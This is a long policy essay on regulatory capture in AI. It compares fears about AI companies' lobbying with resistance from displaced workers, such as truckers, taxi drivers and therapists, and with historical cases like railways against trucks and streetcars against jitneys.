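In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (June 2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues reported 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 of the articles at random from a set they had gathered themselves. The other 75 were Reuters articles from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, chosen to cover the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

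The team first drew up a list of 27 mechanisms in five categories. Two researchers then read each article separately and marked the mechanisms they saw. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44 and none of the same ones for 35. They settled their differences by reviewing the evidence together, and dropped a label if either of them still found the evidence insufficient. Because the final labels depended on what these two researchers could agree on, another pair might have reached a different total.

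The most common category was influence over knowledge and public debate, which includes hyping a technology, playing down its risks, and officials repeating an industry's arguments. The second most common was "elusion of law," which mostly meant ignoring or stretching existing laws on antitrust, privacy, copyright and labor.

The researchers also recorded the arguments that people used to justify these activities, which appeared in 49 articles. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles and complaints about red tape in 15. Appeals to the national interest came next, followed by competitiveness, which appeared in 12. All 11 recurring arguments were reasons to have less regulation, to delay it or to let companies regulate themselves. None was that AI is too dangerous to leave to small companies or open-weight developers, which is the argument companies would need to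 make for exclusionary capture. This gives some support to the view that AI companies will mainly weaken or block rules. However, the researchers based their list partly on studies of industries known for fighting regulation, such as tobacco and oil, so they may have been less likely to notice a company asking for too much regulation.

Their definition counts ordinary lobbying as a capture mechanism. It covers any communication from a person or organization to a public official that aims to influence a decision, even if it fails or does the public no harm. Anthropic's request for mandatory outside reviews would therefore qualify, but Wei and colleagues would count it only if it led to a policy that harmed the public.

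However, leaving lobbying out would barely change the total. It appeared in 40 percent of the articles the researchers gathered but in only 3 percent of those from Reuters, or about a dozen articles in all. The larger problem is that the total includes elusion of law. A company that breaks copyright law to train a model hasn't necessarily influenced any regulator.

Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or whether these tactics change policy, but they urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. A count of tactics in news stories can't establish that this advice is right, though it may be. The study is more useful as a catalogue of what investigators should look for.

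### Safety work as an argument against oversight

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can also use safety research to make the case for weaker oversight. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 account of how the designers of file-sharing networks such as KaZaA used code to get around copyright law. Yew and Judge distinguish technology that helps a company avoid an existing law from technology that helps it shape a future one.

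Encryption can help companies avoid rules. In 2018, Google and Mastercard made a deal to match online advertisements with purchases in shops. They compared encrypted records, so Google could say that neither company saw the other's personally identifiable information, which is often the only kind that privacy laws cover. The encryption protected customers' records from being read, and it helped Google learn more about what people bought.

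The argument about changing future laws concerns safety evaluations, the tests developers run to check models for dangerous abilities. Companies call these tests rigorous when they present their voluntary safety policies, in which they promise stronger protections once a model reaches a certain level of ability. But they call the science of testing immature when lawmakers propose binding rules. In 2024, Amodei wrote about SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, that this immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." OpenAI had made a similar point to the federal government in 2023. Yew and Judge think the two claims reinforce each other. In their view, an immature science needs more research, which AI companies help to fund, and that research makes the tests look more authoritative while the commitments remain voluntary.

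Officials can also mistake a safety technique for a guarantee. Anthropic's Constitutional AI trains a model partly on feedback from another AI system that applies a written set of principles. The European Parliament's archive unit wrote that this "ensures" the AI follows the rules. This training can make good behavior more likely but can't ensure it, and an official who believes otherwise may see less need for human oversight.

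*AI Safety* (2024) raises a related concern about the EU's AI Act. In the April 2021 draft, "safety" mostly meant the safety of people and appeared alongside health and fundamental rights. By December 2023, the paper argues, the emphasis had moved toward the safety of the AI itself. But ChatGPT came out between those dates and could have changed legislators' concerns even without lobbying.

Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety tools fail or that companies are insincere about them. The two claims about evaluations can both be true. A test may be good enough for a company to spot risks in its own model but too crude for a law that tells every developer how to run it. A better sign of motive is whether a company changes its position as the science improves. Amodei changed his, and by 2026 he was asking for mandatory testing. But Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have let evaluators certify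 themselves, which is close to what Yew and Judge fear. They compare company-funded evaluation to credit rating, where banks paid the agencies that rated their bonds, which gave the agencies a reason to rate those bonds well.

### Accusing others of capture

Accusations of regulatory capture can be a way to lobby against regulation, a tactic named in the blog post *Reverse Regulatory Capture*. The tactic should work best on people who distrust large companies. Someone suspicious of OpenAI may oppose a testing requirement because OpenAI supports it, and so help other companies that don't want to be tested.

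A reader of the post asked for an example but got none in reply. Wei and colleagues do cite one from another industry. A 2021 study by L. Adler describes how talk of regulatory capture helped to legitimize the deregulation of Boston's ride-for-hire business. In AI, Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of several accusations of regulatory capture that seem to serve the accuser's interests, including some by Andreessen and his firm, Andreessen Horowitz. In 2023 the firm promised money to political candidates who shared its opposition to "misguided regulatory policy," and one interviewee said that many officials took that phrase to mean any regulation of general-purpose AI.

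The post recommends being as skeptical of companies that oppose regulation as of those that support it. It also suggests checking whether people held the same opinion before they had money at stake. Both suggestions are sensible, but Andreessen's investments don't show whether licensing would create a cartel. A developer that wants a law could also accuse all its critics of reverse capture. People eventually have to judge a bill by its text rather than by the motives of its supporters and opponents.

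### How one law can be both too weak and too strict

An AI law may be weak for large companies and still shut out small ones, so critics who fear weak rules and critics who fear barriers to entry could both be right about it. For example, a law might require every AI developer to publish a long safety report in the format that the three largest developers already use, without requiring any official to read the reports or act on them. The large developers would change nothing, while a start-up would have to hire people to write a report that makes nobody safer.

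A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want a law that requires their current practices, because they would avoid spending more on compliance while their competitors had to catch up. The public may still gain from such a law if the practices are good, but if they are poor, the law protects the large companies from both competition and stricter rules.

Lawmakers can produce a similar result by regulating the companies that use a general-purpose model instead of the company that trained it. An expert at a European think tank raised this possibility in the 2024 interviews. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) examines it with a mathematical model. In the model, a regulator sets a minimum safety standard, a developer builds a general-purpose system, and then a specialist company adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. If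 a weak standard applies only to the specialist, the final product can be less safe than it would be with no regulation. For example, the developer could do less safety work because it knows the specialist will have to make up the difference. Suitable standards for both companies improve the product's safety and performance. The paper doesn't show how often real laws make products less safe in this way, but it gives lawmakers a reason to be wary when a large developer says that only the uses of AI should be regulated.

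The two faults need different fixes, and a legislature can make both. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) rejects both the idea that AI needs no regulation and the idea that Anthropic and OpenAI should be left to find the solution. The Illinois law's revenue threshold exempts small companies. Whether the law is strict enough for large ones will depend partly on its yearly audits, which may be lenient if the auditor can't afford to lose a client the size of Google.

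## The view that displaced industries and professions will be the main obstacle

A third group thinks that critics who fear barriers to entry or weak laws should focus on the people whose work AI can do, instead of on the AI companies. In most of the historical cases, the business that asked for restrictions was losing customers to the new technology, as the railways were to trucks. On this view, truck drivers, therapists, lawyers and actors are the closest match to the railways today.

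### Why people resist new technology

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, in *The Lever of Riches* (1990) and several later essays, treated resistance to new technology as a sensible choice by people who expect to lose from it. A better technique usually wins in the market, so the losers turn to politics or force. Craft guilds, for example, fixed the tools and methods their members could use. Mokyr thought resistance was weakest where several states competed, as in early modern Europe, because an inventor whom one ruler turned away could take the idea to another.

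In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues that workers mainly resist technologies that replace them rather than those that make them more productive. In his view, they succeed when the government fears them more than it wants the technology. By the 1810s the British government wanted the technology, and it sent about 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites, textile workers who smashed machines. Frey points out that workers now have votes, which the Luddites lacked.

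Calestous Juma, who studied innovation policy at Harvard, collected cases from coffee to genetically modified crops in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016). He found that opponents often talk about health or safety when they also fear for their income or way of life. He thought resistance was strongest when people expect a few to get the benefits and everyone to share the risks. American dairy farmers persuaded Congress to tax margarine in 1886, and several states required sellers to dye it pink. The farmers said they were protecting shoppers from fraud, and some grocers did pass margarine off as butter. Labels would have dealt with that fraud without making margarine hard to sell, as the pink dye did.

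These histories are more useful for explaining why people resist new technologies than for predicting whether the resistance will succeed, because historians tend to write about famous fights and seldom about technologies that nobody opposed.

### The tools available

Some displaced groups can use existing laws to obstruct AI. Every American state, for example, restricts who may practice law. In January 2023 the start-up DoNotPay dropped a plan to have an AI coach a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece. Its founder, Joshua Browder, said state bar officials had threatened to prosecute him.

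Another tool is a rule requiring a human to be present. Suppose a truck driver costs $90,000 a year. A company that must keep a person in the cab of a driverless truck still pays the $90,000, on top of the sensors and computers. Federal rules limit a truck driver to 11 hours of driving in a shift. If that limit applied to the person on board, the truck would also have to stop after 11 hours. The technology would remain legal, but few companies would have a reason to buy it.

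Copyright owners can sue AI developers. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, sued Ross Intelligence in 2020 for copying Westlaw material to train a competing AI tool. Ross closed in early 2021 and blamed the cost of the lawsuit. Four years later, a federal judge rejected its main defense. A large developer can survive such a case, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded pirated books. Copyright owners may therefore unintentionally protect frontier developers from smaller rivals.

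Displaced groups can also ask lawmakers to make AI companies liable for harm, or bargain with employers for limits on AI. Unions have tried several of these tactics against driverless vehicles.

### Driverless trucks in California

In 2018 California began letting companies test cars with nobody at the wheel, but it kept its ban on autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*, attributes the ban partly to union objections about jobs. The Teamsters union, which represents many truck drivers, then sponsored a bill to require a human safety driver in heavy trucks for at least five more years. Highway safety advocates supported the bill, and technology companies and chambers of commerce opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023).

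The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and a year later he vetoed a nearly identical one. By then, as Newsom (2024) wrote in his *AB 2286 Veto Message*, 35 jurisdictions had authorized tests of heavy driverless vehicles, and California was the only state that actively prohibited them.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles lifted the ban on driverless trucks in April 2026. A company must now test its trucks for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before it can deploy them, according to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Driverless trucks still may not carry hazardous materials, bulk liquids or oversized loads.

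In August the union sued to have the rules repealed. The Teamsters (2026) argue that the DMV ignored the danger of sharing a road with 80,000-pound vehicles that companies are still testing. They also object that the DMV avoided a full study of the economic effects by using a shortened procedure meant for changes with less than $50 million in costs or benefits in the first year. According to the lawsuit, the DMV claimed that autonomous trucks would not eliminate a single job, which would be hard to defend because the trucks need no driver.

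Days later, Aurora and Kodiak received the state's first permits to test autonomous trucks, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reported. But the union may still succeed without the court, because Xavier Becerra promised during his campaign for governor to reverse the truck rules and won in November, according to *Xavier Becerra beats Trump-backed Steve Hilton in California governor's race* (Trageser, 2026).

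California's ban on heavy driverless vehicles lasted eight years under the 2018 rules, but it delayed driverless freight by less than that. Aurora did not begin regular driverless deliveries in Texas until 2025, so the technology was not ready for most of that time. The ban also mostly moved development elsewhere rather than stopping it. Companies developed their trucks in other states, the Missoula Current reported, and Aurora has since shown that it can complete a 1,000-mile driverless operation. This fits Mokyr's point about competing states. California probably lost a year or two of driverless freight, and the rest of the country may have lost very little.

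### Robotaxis

Taxi and ride-hailing drivers have done better than truckers, at least in the Northeast. In February 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York withdrew a proposal to allow commercial robotaxis outside New York City. Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to pushback from lawmakers and labor. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents 28,000 drivers, called the withdrawal a "sensible decision" (The Star, *New York Governor Hochul pulls robotaxi pilot expansion proposal*, 2026). At the end of March, New York City let its own test of eight Waymo cars expire (Zipper, *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype*, 2026).

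After a state official met labor leaders, including the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers, the Massachusetts governor's office dropped a provision that would have legalized robotaxis (Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*). An Illinois bill to start an autonomous vehicle pilot program had also stalled by November, while ride-hailing drivers warned of lost jobs (Shepherd, 2026, *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls*).

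Some opponents want to allow robotaxis only with a person inside. The Teamsters support a Massachusetts bill that would require this. The bill's title mentions only safety, but the bill also addresses workforce concerns, according to the Revere Journal's *Mass. Teamsters push bill to require human control in driverless cars* (2025). Minneapolis considered a similar rule in September 2026, and Hughes (2026), in *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*, judged that protecting jobs was a bigger motive than safety. A proposed Boston ordinance would also keep robotaxis out until the city had studied their effect on drivers' employment, according to Bloomberg's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025). That study wouldn't show whether robotaxis are safe, so at least part of the ordinance exists to protect drivers.

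Boston councilor Enrique Pepén said openly at a hearing that his main concern was "the loss of jobs and livelihoods," as Understanding AI's *Unions want to ban driverless taxis* reported. Uber's motives are less clear. In September 2026 it sided with a union to slow driverless cars. The company took on the taxi industry a decade ago, and it now faces a rival that doesn't need drivers. Sellers (2026), in *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union*, thought the move had more to do with Waymo than with workers.

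Understanding AI suggested that robotaxis could become ubiquitous in Republican states and illegal in Democratic ones. California is an exception, since Waymo was making more than a million passenger trips a month there by September 2025. Timing may explain part of the difference. Robotaxis have carried passengers in California since 2021, so a ban there would take away a service people already use, while Boston residents have never had one to lose.

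### Contracts on the docks and in Hollywood

In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, argued mainly about pay and jobs, though its leaders also called automation a threat to national security. The contract that members ratified in February 2025 runs until September 2030. It keeps a ban on fully automated equipment and lets ports add semi-automated cranes only if they guarantee union members jobs. No legislature voted on these terms, and the businesses that ship goods through the ports took no part in negotiating them.

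Hollywood's writers and actors also went on strike in 2023 and won terms on AI. Studios agreed not to treat AI output as a writer's work or require writers to use AI. They also agreed to get an actor's consent, and to pay, before using the actor's digital replica. The unions' stated reasons concerned control of one's work and likeness more than physical safety. The terms on replicas mostly require studios to pay for using the technology rather than stopping them from using it. Juma describes a similar bargain from the 1940s, when American musicians refused to make records until the record companies agreed to pay into a fund for unemployed musicians.

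A contract binds only the companies that sign it. A filmmaker with no union contract can use AI however the law allows and sell the film to the same audience. A shipping company with cargo bound for Savannah has fewer ways to avoid the dockworkers' contract, because their union covers all the major ports on that coast. The dockworkers' restrictions are therefore likely to cause more delay than the writers', at least until 2030, when the union will have to win them again.

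### Therapists, doctors and lawyers

In August 2025, Illinois barred companies from offering AI therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork but may not let it make treatment decisions or talk with clients as a therapist would. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The state chapter of the National Association of Social Workers backed the law. In its announcement, the state said the law would protect patients from unqualified AI products and protect the jobs of mental health providers.

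The makers of Ash, an AI therapy app, stopped accepting users in Illinois, the Associated Press reported that September. They complained that the law banned products like theirs but not general chatbots. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the complaint has some merit. People in Chicago can still discuss depression with ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not market as therapy. The law may have removed the specialized products and left people with chatbots that weren't designed for therapy.

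California's narrower rule, which took effect in January 2026, forbids an AI product to imply that its medical advice comes from a licensed professional. It still lets a chatbot explain a blood test. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored the bill with a large healthcare union. A New York Senate bill introduced in 2025 went much further. It proposed to make a chatbot's owner liable for advice that only a licensed professional may give, including legal and medical advice, even if the owner warned users that they were talking to a machine.

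Utah, by contrast, can temporarily relax its rules for a company that tests an AI product under supervision, and it has let one company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI issues new acne prescriptions from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, Becker's Hospital Review reported. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions afterward up to the 500th patient, and after that checks a weekly sample.

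Prescribing is one of the most closely guarded tasks in medicine, so Utah's pilots suggest that a licensed profession can't always keep AI out. But the pilots are small, and acne cream is a cautious place to start. The more useful difference from Illinois is that Utah loosens supervision as evidence accumulates, whereas an Illinois company that showed its AI was safer than the average therapist would still need the legislature to change the law.

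### The case for these restrictions

Opponents of the restrictions tend to treat the safety arguments as a pretext. R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026) calls the union's new course "obstructionist." But some of the harms are well documented. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. During a blackout in December 2025, Waymo's cars in the city stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and an emergency dispatcher who called for help spent 53 minutes on hold. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*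 (2026), a background paper for legislators, describes both episodes.

A person in each car could have driven it out of the way, so a rule requiring one isn't purely a pretext. But California found cheaper remedies. Companies must now answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, and those officials can order robotaxis out of an area.

Delay can also lead to preventable deaths. About 40,000 Americans die in vehicle collisions each year, and autonomous vehicles could significantly reduce collisions, according to the Assembly's paper. Companies have reported two deaths and seven serious injuries to federal regulators since 2021, but those totals are hard to interpret without a comparison to human drivers over the same kind of miles. The paper also cites a 2026 poll in which 85 percent of Americans were concerned about driverless trucks and 61 percent said minimum government safety requirements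 would address their concerns about driverless vehicles. Companies that resist modest safety rules may therefore be making a ban more likely.

The other defense is that workers who lose income to a new technology are rarely compensated. Suppose robotaxis save a million riders in a city $50 a year each and cost 2,000 drivers $20,000 a year each. Riders gain $50 million, drivers lose $40 million, and the city is $10 million better off. The riders could repay the drivers in full and keep the difference, which would be better for everyone than a ban. Without that repayment, a driver who demands a ban isn't being unreasonable.

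Those losses can last for years. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs were still earning about 25 percent less several years later than they otherwise would have. Whole generations can also lose. Frey cites the economic historian Robert Allen's estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. The Luddites were right that the machines would hurt them, though their descendants became much richer.

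### Whether these rules reach frontier models

Almost all of these restrictions apply to a particular use of AI. A rule that requires a person in a self-driving truck doesn't affect how OpenAI trains a model or tests whether it could help someone make biological weapons. Frontier safety laws don't help displaced workers much, since a therapist in Illinois, for example, gains nothing when Google has to hire an auditor.

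Dean Ball, a policy researcher, argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a central AI regulator would become a "chokepoint" where lawyers, teachers, media companies, and the healthcare and finance industries could all lobby to slow AI down. They might ask it to require licensed humans to review any AI output that competes with licensed work, and Ball cites a Nevada bill with a provision of this kind. He adds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. He would rather have legislatures settle these conflicts in the open, and he prefers competing private overseers to a single government agency.

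California's driverless trucks don't fit Ball's view well, because the legislature voted twice to keep a human in the cab and the regulator, the DMV, still opened the market. But the DMV answers to the governor, and a new governor may reverse its decision. It also regulates vehicles, so lawyers and teachers have no reason to lobby it, whereas they might lobby an agency with power over all AI. Whether Ball is right to worry therefore depends on the agency's powers. A law firm would gain little from lobbying a body that could act only on catastrophic risks, but a great deal from lobbying one that could decide whether AI is "safe" for any purpose.

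Displaced groups could also affect frontier developers through copyright suits over training data. A law like the one proposed in New York would make developers change a general-purpose model, or at least block many of its answers, because the same model writes poems and interprets contracts. Preemption could also draw these groups into fights over safety law. A federal safety bill that broadly overrode state AI laws might void the Illinois therapy law along with state safety laws, which would give therapists a reason to oppose a bill they otherwise wouldn't care about.

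Unions sometimes support frontier safety laws too. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, backed SB 1047, the California safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, although the bill dealt with catastrophic harm and gave performers no special protection. The union's members may have worried about catastrophes like anyone else, or they may have hoped to slow AI in general.

### Where the three views part

The three views differ partly over whether incumbents' rules delay a technology or mostly move it elsewhere, as with California's trucks. Anyone who thinks the delay is real must also explain why it happens only in some cases. Competition between states, control of a bottleneck such as a port, and the number of people who already use the technology could all matter. The views also differ over whether AI developers want strict rules or lax ones, and people who worry most about displaced industries think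 the developers' wishes may not decide the matter. The last disagreement is about whether better institutions would change the outcome. If a well-designed regulator can resist all of these groups, it matters less which of them pushes hardest. If it can't, Ball's warning about creating one deserves more weight, and so does the objection that some of the companies want AI left unregulated.

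## Transport: railways against trucks, streetcars against jitneys, dealers against direct sales

Transport companies have fought substitutes for almost two centuries, so their record is a good test of whether protective rules delay a technology or mostly move it elsewhere. The results vary widely. American truckers kept most newcomers out for 45 years, while taxi owners lost much of their protection in less than ten.

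### Railways and truck weights

By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks. Trucks carried only about 4 percent of intercity freight, but railways already saw them as a threat on short trips and small loads. Texas and Louisiana favored railways unusually blatantly by tying truck limits to railway stations. Stigler compared the states statistically to find out whether railways had influenced the limits elsewhere.

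He started from three groups with an interest in truck weights. Farmers owned nearly a million trucks and wanted high limits. Railways wanted low limits, but they had less to fear in states where they carried freight a long way, because trucks of the time competed poorly over long distances. The public wanted to protect its roads, which was less of a worry where the roads were strong. For four-wheel trucks in 48 states in 1932–33, he arrived at this equation, with the limit in thousands of pounds:

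limit = 12.28 + 0.0336 × (farm trucks per 1,000 agricultural workers) + 0.0287 × (average rail haul in miles) + 0.2641 × (percentage of highways with a high-quality surface)

Illinois, for example, had 115 farm trucks per 1,000 agricultural workers, an average rail haul of 208 miles and good surfaces on about 10 percent of its highways. The equation gives a weight limit of 24,700 pounds, and the actual limit was 24,000.

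Among states alike in farm trucks and roads, those where railways hauled freight 100 miles farther on average tended to have truck weight limits about 2,900 pounds higher, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 800 to 5,000 pounds. For six-wheel trucks, the difference was nearly 7,900 pounds. This pattern fits railway influence, because railways had most reason to lobby for low limits where hauls were short and trucks could take their customers.

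The result for road quality is less certain. States where the share of good highway was ten percentage points higher had weight limits about 2,600 pounds higher for four-wheel trucks. The estimate for six-wheel trucks is almost the same size, but it is so imprecise that the true figure could easily be zero. Stigler nevertheless described all three factors as statistically significant. Together they account for half of the variation between states in the four-wheel limits (an R-squared of 0.50) and a quarter of the variation in the six-wheel limits.

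A comparison of states at one moment can't show that railways lobbied for the limits, or that limits fell after they lobbied. Vermont, New Hampshire and Maine had short rail hauls and low limits, but legislators there may have wanted to protect old bridges. Stigler also had to assume that a railway's average haul was the same in every state it crossed, and he conceded that states might build good roads because they already had many trucks. Louisiana is stronger evidence because its limit of 13,400 pounds was the lowest in the country and about 6,200 pounds below the equation's prediction, and the wording of its rule suggests that railways influenced it.

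Stigler did not estimate how much freight the weight limits kept on the railways. The limits can't have held trucking back for long, given how much it grew afterward. States raised them as roads improved, and trucks of up to 80,000 pounds now use the interstate highways.

### How truckers became the incumbents

Railways also wanted governments to decide who could run a truck. According to Moore in *Unfinished Business in Motor Carrier Deregulation*, pressure and lawsuits from railways were the main force behind state regulation of trucks and buses between 1914 and 1931. California began regulating them only after railways sued its commission. But in the mid-1920s the Supreme Court held that states could not regulate interstate transport, so a trucker could escape most state controls by crossing a state line.

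The trucking industry opposed federal regulation until the mid-1930s. Then the Supreme Court struck down the National Industrial Recovery Act, a New Deal law that had let truckers agree on rules of conduct that restricted competition. After losing that protection, the American Trucking Associations supported federal regulation, and Congress passed the Motor Carrier Act of 1935.

The public reason for regulating trucking was to prevent "destructive competition." Truckers would supposedly cut prices until only one company was left, which would then refuse to serve small towns. Taylor scorns this theory in *Regulation of Trucking by the States* but acknowledges that many economists believed it at the time. During the Depression, the public was also worried about jobs.

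The Motor Carrier Act of 1935 gave the Interstate Commerce Commission power over which truckers could carry what, and where. Companies already operating in 1935 could keep their routes if they could document past service, though the commission granted fewer than a third of some 89,000 such claims. A newcomer had to show that no licensed carrier could do the work. If an existing carrier offered to do it, the commission turned the newcomer down. Truckers had to file their prices 30 days in advance, which gave competitors time to object, and in 1948 Congress exempted truckers from antitrust law when they set prices together. By the 1970s the right to serve a route sold for hundreds of thousands of dollars.

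The best evidence of how much regulation raised trucking prices comes from poultry. Farmers had persuaded Congress to exempt agricultural goods from the Act, and in the 1950s the Supreme Court ruled that fresh and frozen poultry counted as agricultural. The Department of Agriculture found that the price of trucking fresh poultry then fell by a third on average, and frozen poultry by 36 percent. Cooked poultry remained regulated, and in 1972 the National Broiler Council, whose members paid the freight bills, testified that shipping it cost nearly 50 percent more than shipping fresh poultry. The goods were similar enough that regulation probably explains most of the gap.

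The barrier fell partly because Presidents Ford and Carter appointed commissioners who favored competition and who loosened the rules before Congress acted. The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 then shifted the burden of proof to existing carriers, who had to show that a new service would be against the public interest. Lost revenue alone was no longer enough. The number of licensed carriers rose from 17,000 in 1980 to more than 40,000 in 1990. By late 1983 rates for full truckloads had fallen by about 25 percent. The recession of the early 1980s may explain some of that drop, but a Brookings Institution study that Taylor cites, which tried to allow for other causes, estimated that rates for smaller shipments were 17 percent lower in 1989 than they would have been under the old rules, and that customers were saving $20 billion a year.

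Some of what customers gained from the reform came at drivers' expense. Before the reform, unionized truckers at licensed companies earned about 50 percent more than comparable workers elsewhere. From the late 1970s to 1985, their contract wages fell 12 percent and the unionized share of the workforce dropped from around 60 percent to 28 percent. The Teamsters had good reason to resist, and their opposition had helped stop an earlier reform in 1971.

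The union and the trucking companies also warned that open entry would cause more accidents, but the rate of fatal truck accidents per mile fell by 40 percent between 1978 and 1989. Accident rates were falling in states with and without their own trucking controls, so the reform doesn't explain the whole decline, but it clearly didn't cause the increase that its opponents predicted. A California study found that safety depended on how often officials inspected trucks rather than on whether the state controlled entry and prices. A government could therefore keep the inspections and drop the entry controls.

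At the start of 1992, 42 states still regulated truck trips within their borders. A federal official testified that rates for trips within Texas were 40 percent higher than for comparable interstate trips. Some truckers drove goods over a state line and back to avoid the rules. Congress ended most of these state controls with a preemption law that took effect in 1995, 60 years after truckers had helped create the federal controls.

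### Streetcars and jitneys

In July 1914 a Los Angeles motorist named L.P. Draper picked up a man at a streetcar stop and charged him a nickel, the same as the streetcar fare. "Jitney", slang for a nickel, soon became the name for any private car that carried several passengers this way. Jitneys could be almost twice as fast as streetcars. Kansas City went from no jitneys to 200 in two weeks, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *Way Before Uber* (2022), an extract from a book by the journalist Tom Standage.

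Streetcar companies, which usually held exclusive franchises from the city, asked for rules covering almost every part of the jitney business. The standard study of these rules is *The Jitneys* (Eckert and Hilton, 1972), which the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, summarizes. Some cities required jitney operators to win a franchise in a local vote. Some set minimum working hours, which drove out people who carried passengers on the way to their day jobs. Others kept jitneys off the main streets or made them run long routes through areas with few passengers. A streetcar trade journal described such routes as a way of "exterminating the jitney under the guise of regulating it."

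The heaviest burden was usually the bond, a guarantee that money would be available to pay accident victims. The streetcar companies' national association recommended a bond of $10,000 per vehicle. A driver had to find a company willing to guarantee that sum, though he did not have to put it up himself. His car might be worth $300, according to a Seattle newspaper of the time quoted by MyNorthwest.

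For Atlanta's jitney ordinance, we have evidence of intent that is missing for most truck limits. In March 1915 a councilman proposed requiring jitneys to have a $10,000 bond and a $100 license, both higher than for any other motor vehicle in the city. Preston Arkwright, president of the streetcar company, helped draft the ordinance, lobbied for it at council meetings and offered the company's lawyers to defend it (Chambliss 2008, *A Question of Progress and Welfare*). The head of the jitney operators' association said $13 was a record day's takings, so earning the license fee alone would have taken almost eight such days. The company also tried to have the state classify jitneys as common carriers, and operators feared this would force them to carry Black passengers and lose white ones. The council said the ordinance was meant to promote safety.

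Safety was a real concern. Accidents in Los Angeles rose by 22 percent in 1915, and jitneys were involved in a quarter of them. Cities also had money at stake, because streetcar companies paid taxes and often maintained the pavement. The companies argued that jitneys took their most profitable passengers, those on short rush-hour trips, whose fares paid for service to distant suburbs. In *Competition's Moment*, a study of Canadian cities, Davis (1989) thinks the companies were wrong. Vancouver needed 70 percent more streetcars at rush hour than during the rest of the day, and the extra cars and drivers were expensive to keep for a few busy hours. Jitneys could have reduced that cost.

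By the end of 1915, 125 of the 175 cities with jitneys had passed rules against them. The usual estimate for that year is 62,000 jitneys, a figure the Independent Institute takes from Eckert and Hilton. The number had fallen by 90 percent by 1918, according to Gizmodo, which would leave about 6,000. The starting figure is uncertain. A trade magazine estimated only 24,000 in 1916 by doubling its subscriber count to include drivers who didn't subscribe. Local figures also suggest a decline. San Francisco had 2,000 jitneys during its world's fair in 1915, and in August 1916 the city limited the number of drivers to 700, according to *jitneys or sharing economy of 1915* (2016).

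The rules were only one cause of the jitneys' collapse. In Winnipeg, the number of cars working as taxis, including jitneys, fell from 663 in 1915 to 450 in 1917, before the city banned jitneys in 1918, according to Taxi Library's *Winnipeg Cab History*. Saltzman and Solomon note in *Jitney Operations in the United States* that many drivers forgot to allow for wear on their cars and had no money to replace them. Parts and fuel were also scarce. But in Jersey City, where the mayor kept the streetcar company from getting such ordinances passed or enforced, jitneys survived and grew into dozens of small bus companies, which suggests that the rules caused much of the decline elsewhere.

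Streetcar companies got rid of the jitneys but still lost passengers. Some jitney riders bought cars, and buses were cheaper to run than streetcars. Streetcar companies that had fought motor vehicles operated 370 buses in 1922 and 8,277 in 1927. Eckert and Hilton blamed the suppression of jitneys for much of what was wrong with urban transport in their own time. Davis finds that plausible but notes that they did not try to prove it systematically. Chesney, in *The Return of the Jitneys*, complains that free-market writers have drawn simple lessons from this history and neglected the drivers, who risked injury and wore out their own cars. Many of the jitney ordinances were still in force in 1973, when Saltzman and Solomon worried that they would obstruct a new kind of bus that passengers could order by telephone.

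### Britain's red flag laws

Britain's Locomotive Acts are the most famous laws that held back the car, though they are one of the less certain examples of capture. An 1861 act limited steam vehicles to 10 miles per hour on open roads and 5 in towns. In 1865 Parliament cut these limits to 4 and 2 and required a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, warn riders and help frightened horses to pass. In 1878 Parliament dropped the national requirement for a flag and shortened the distance to 20 yards, so the first British motorists still needed someone to walk ahead, but without a flag.

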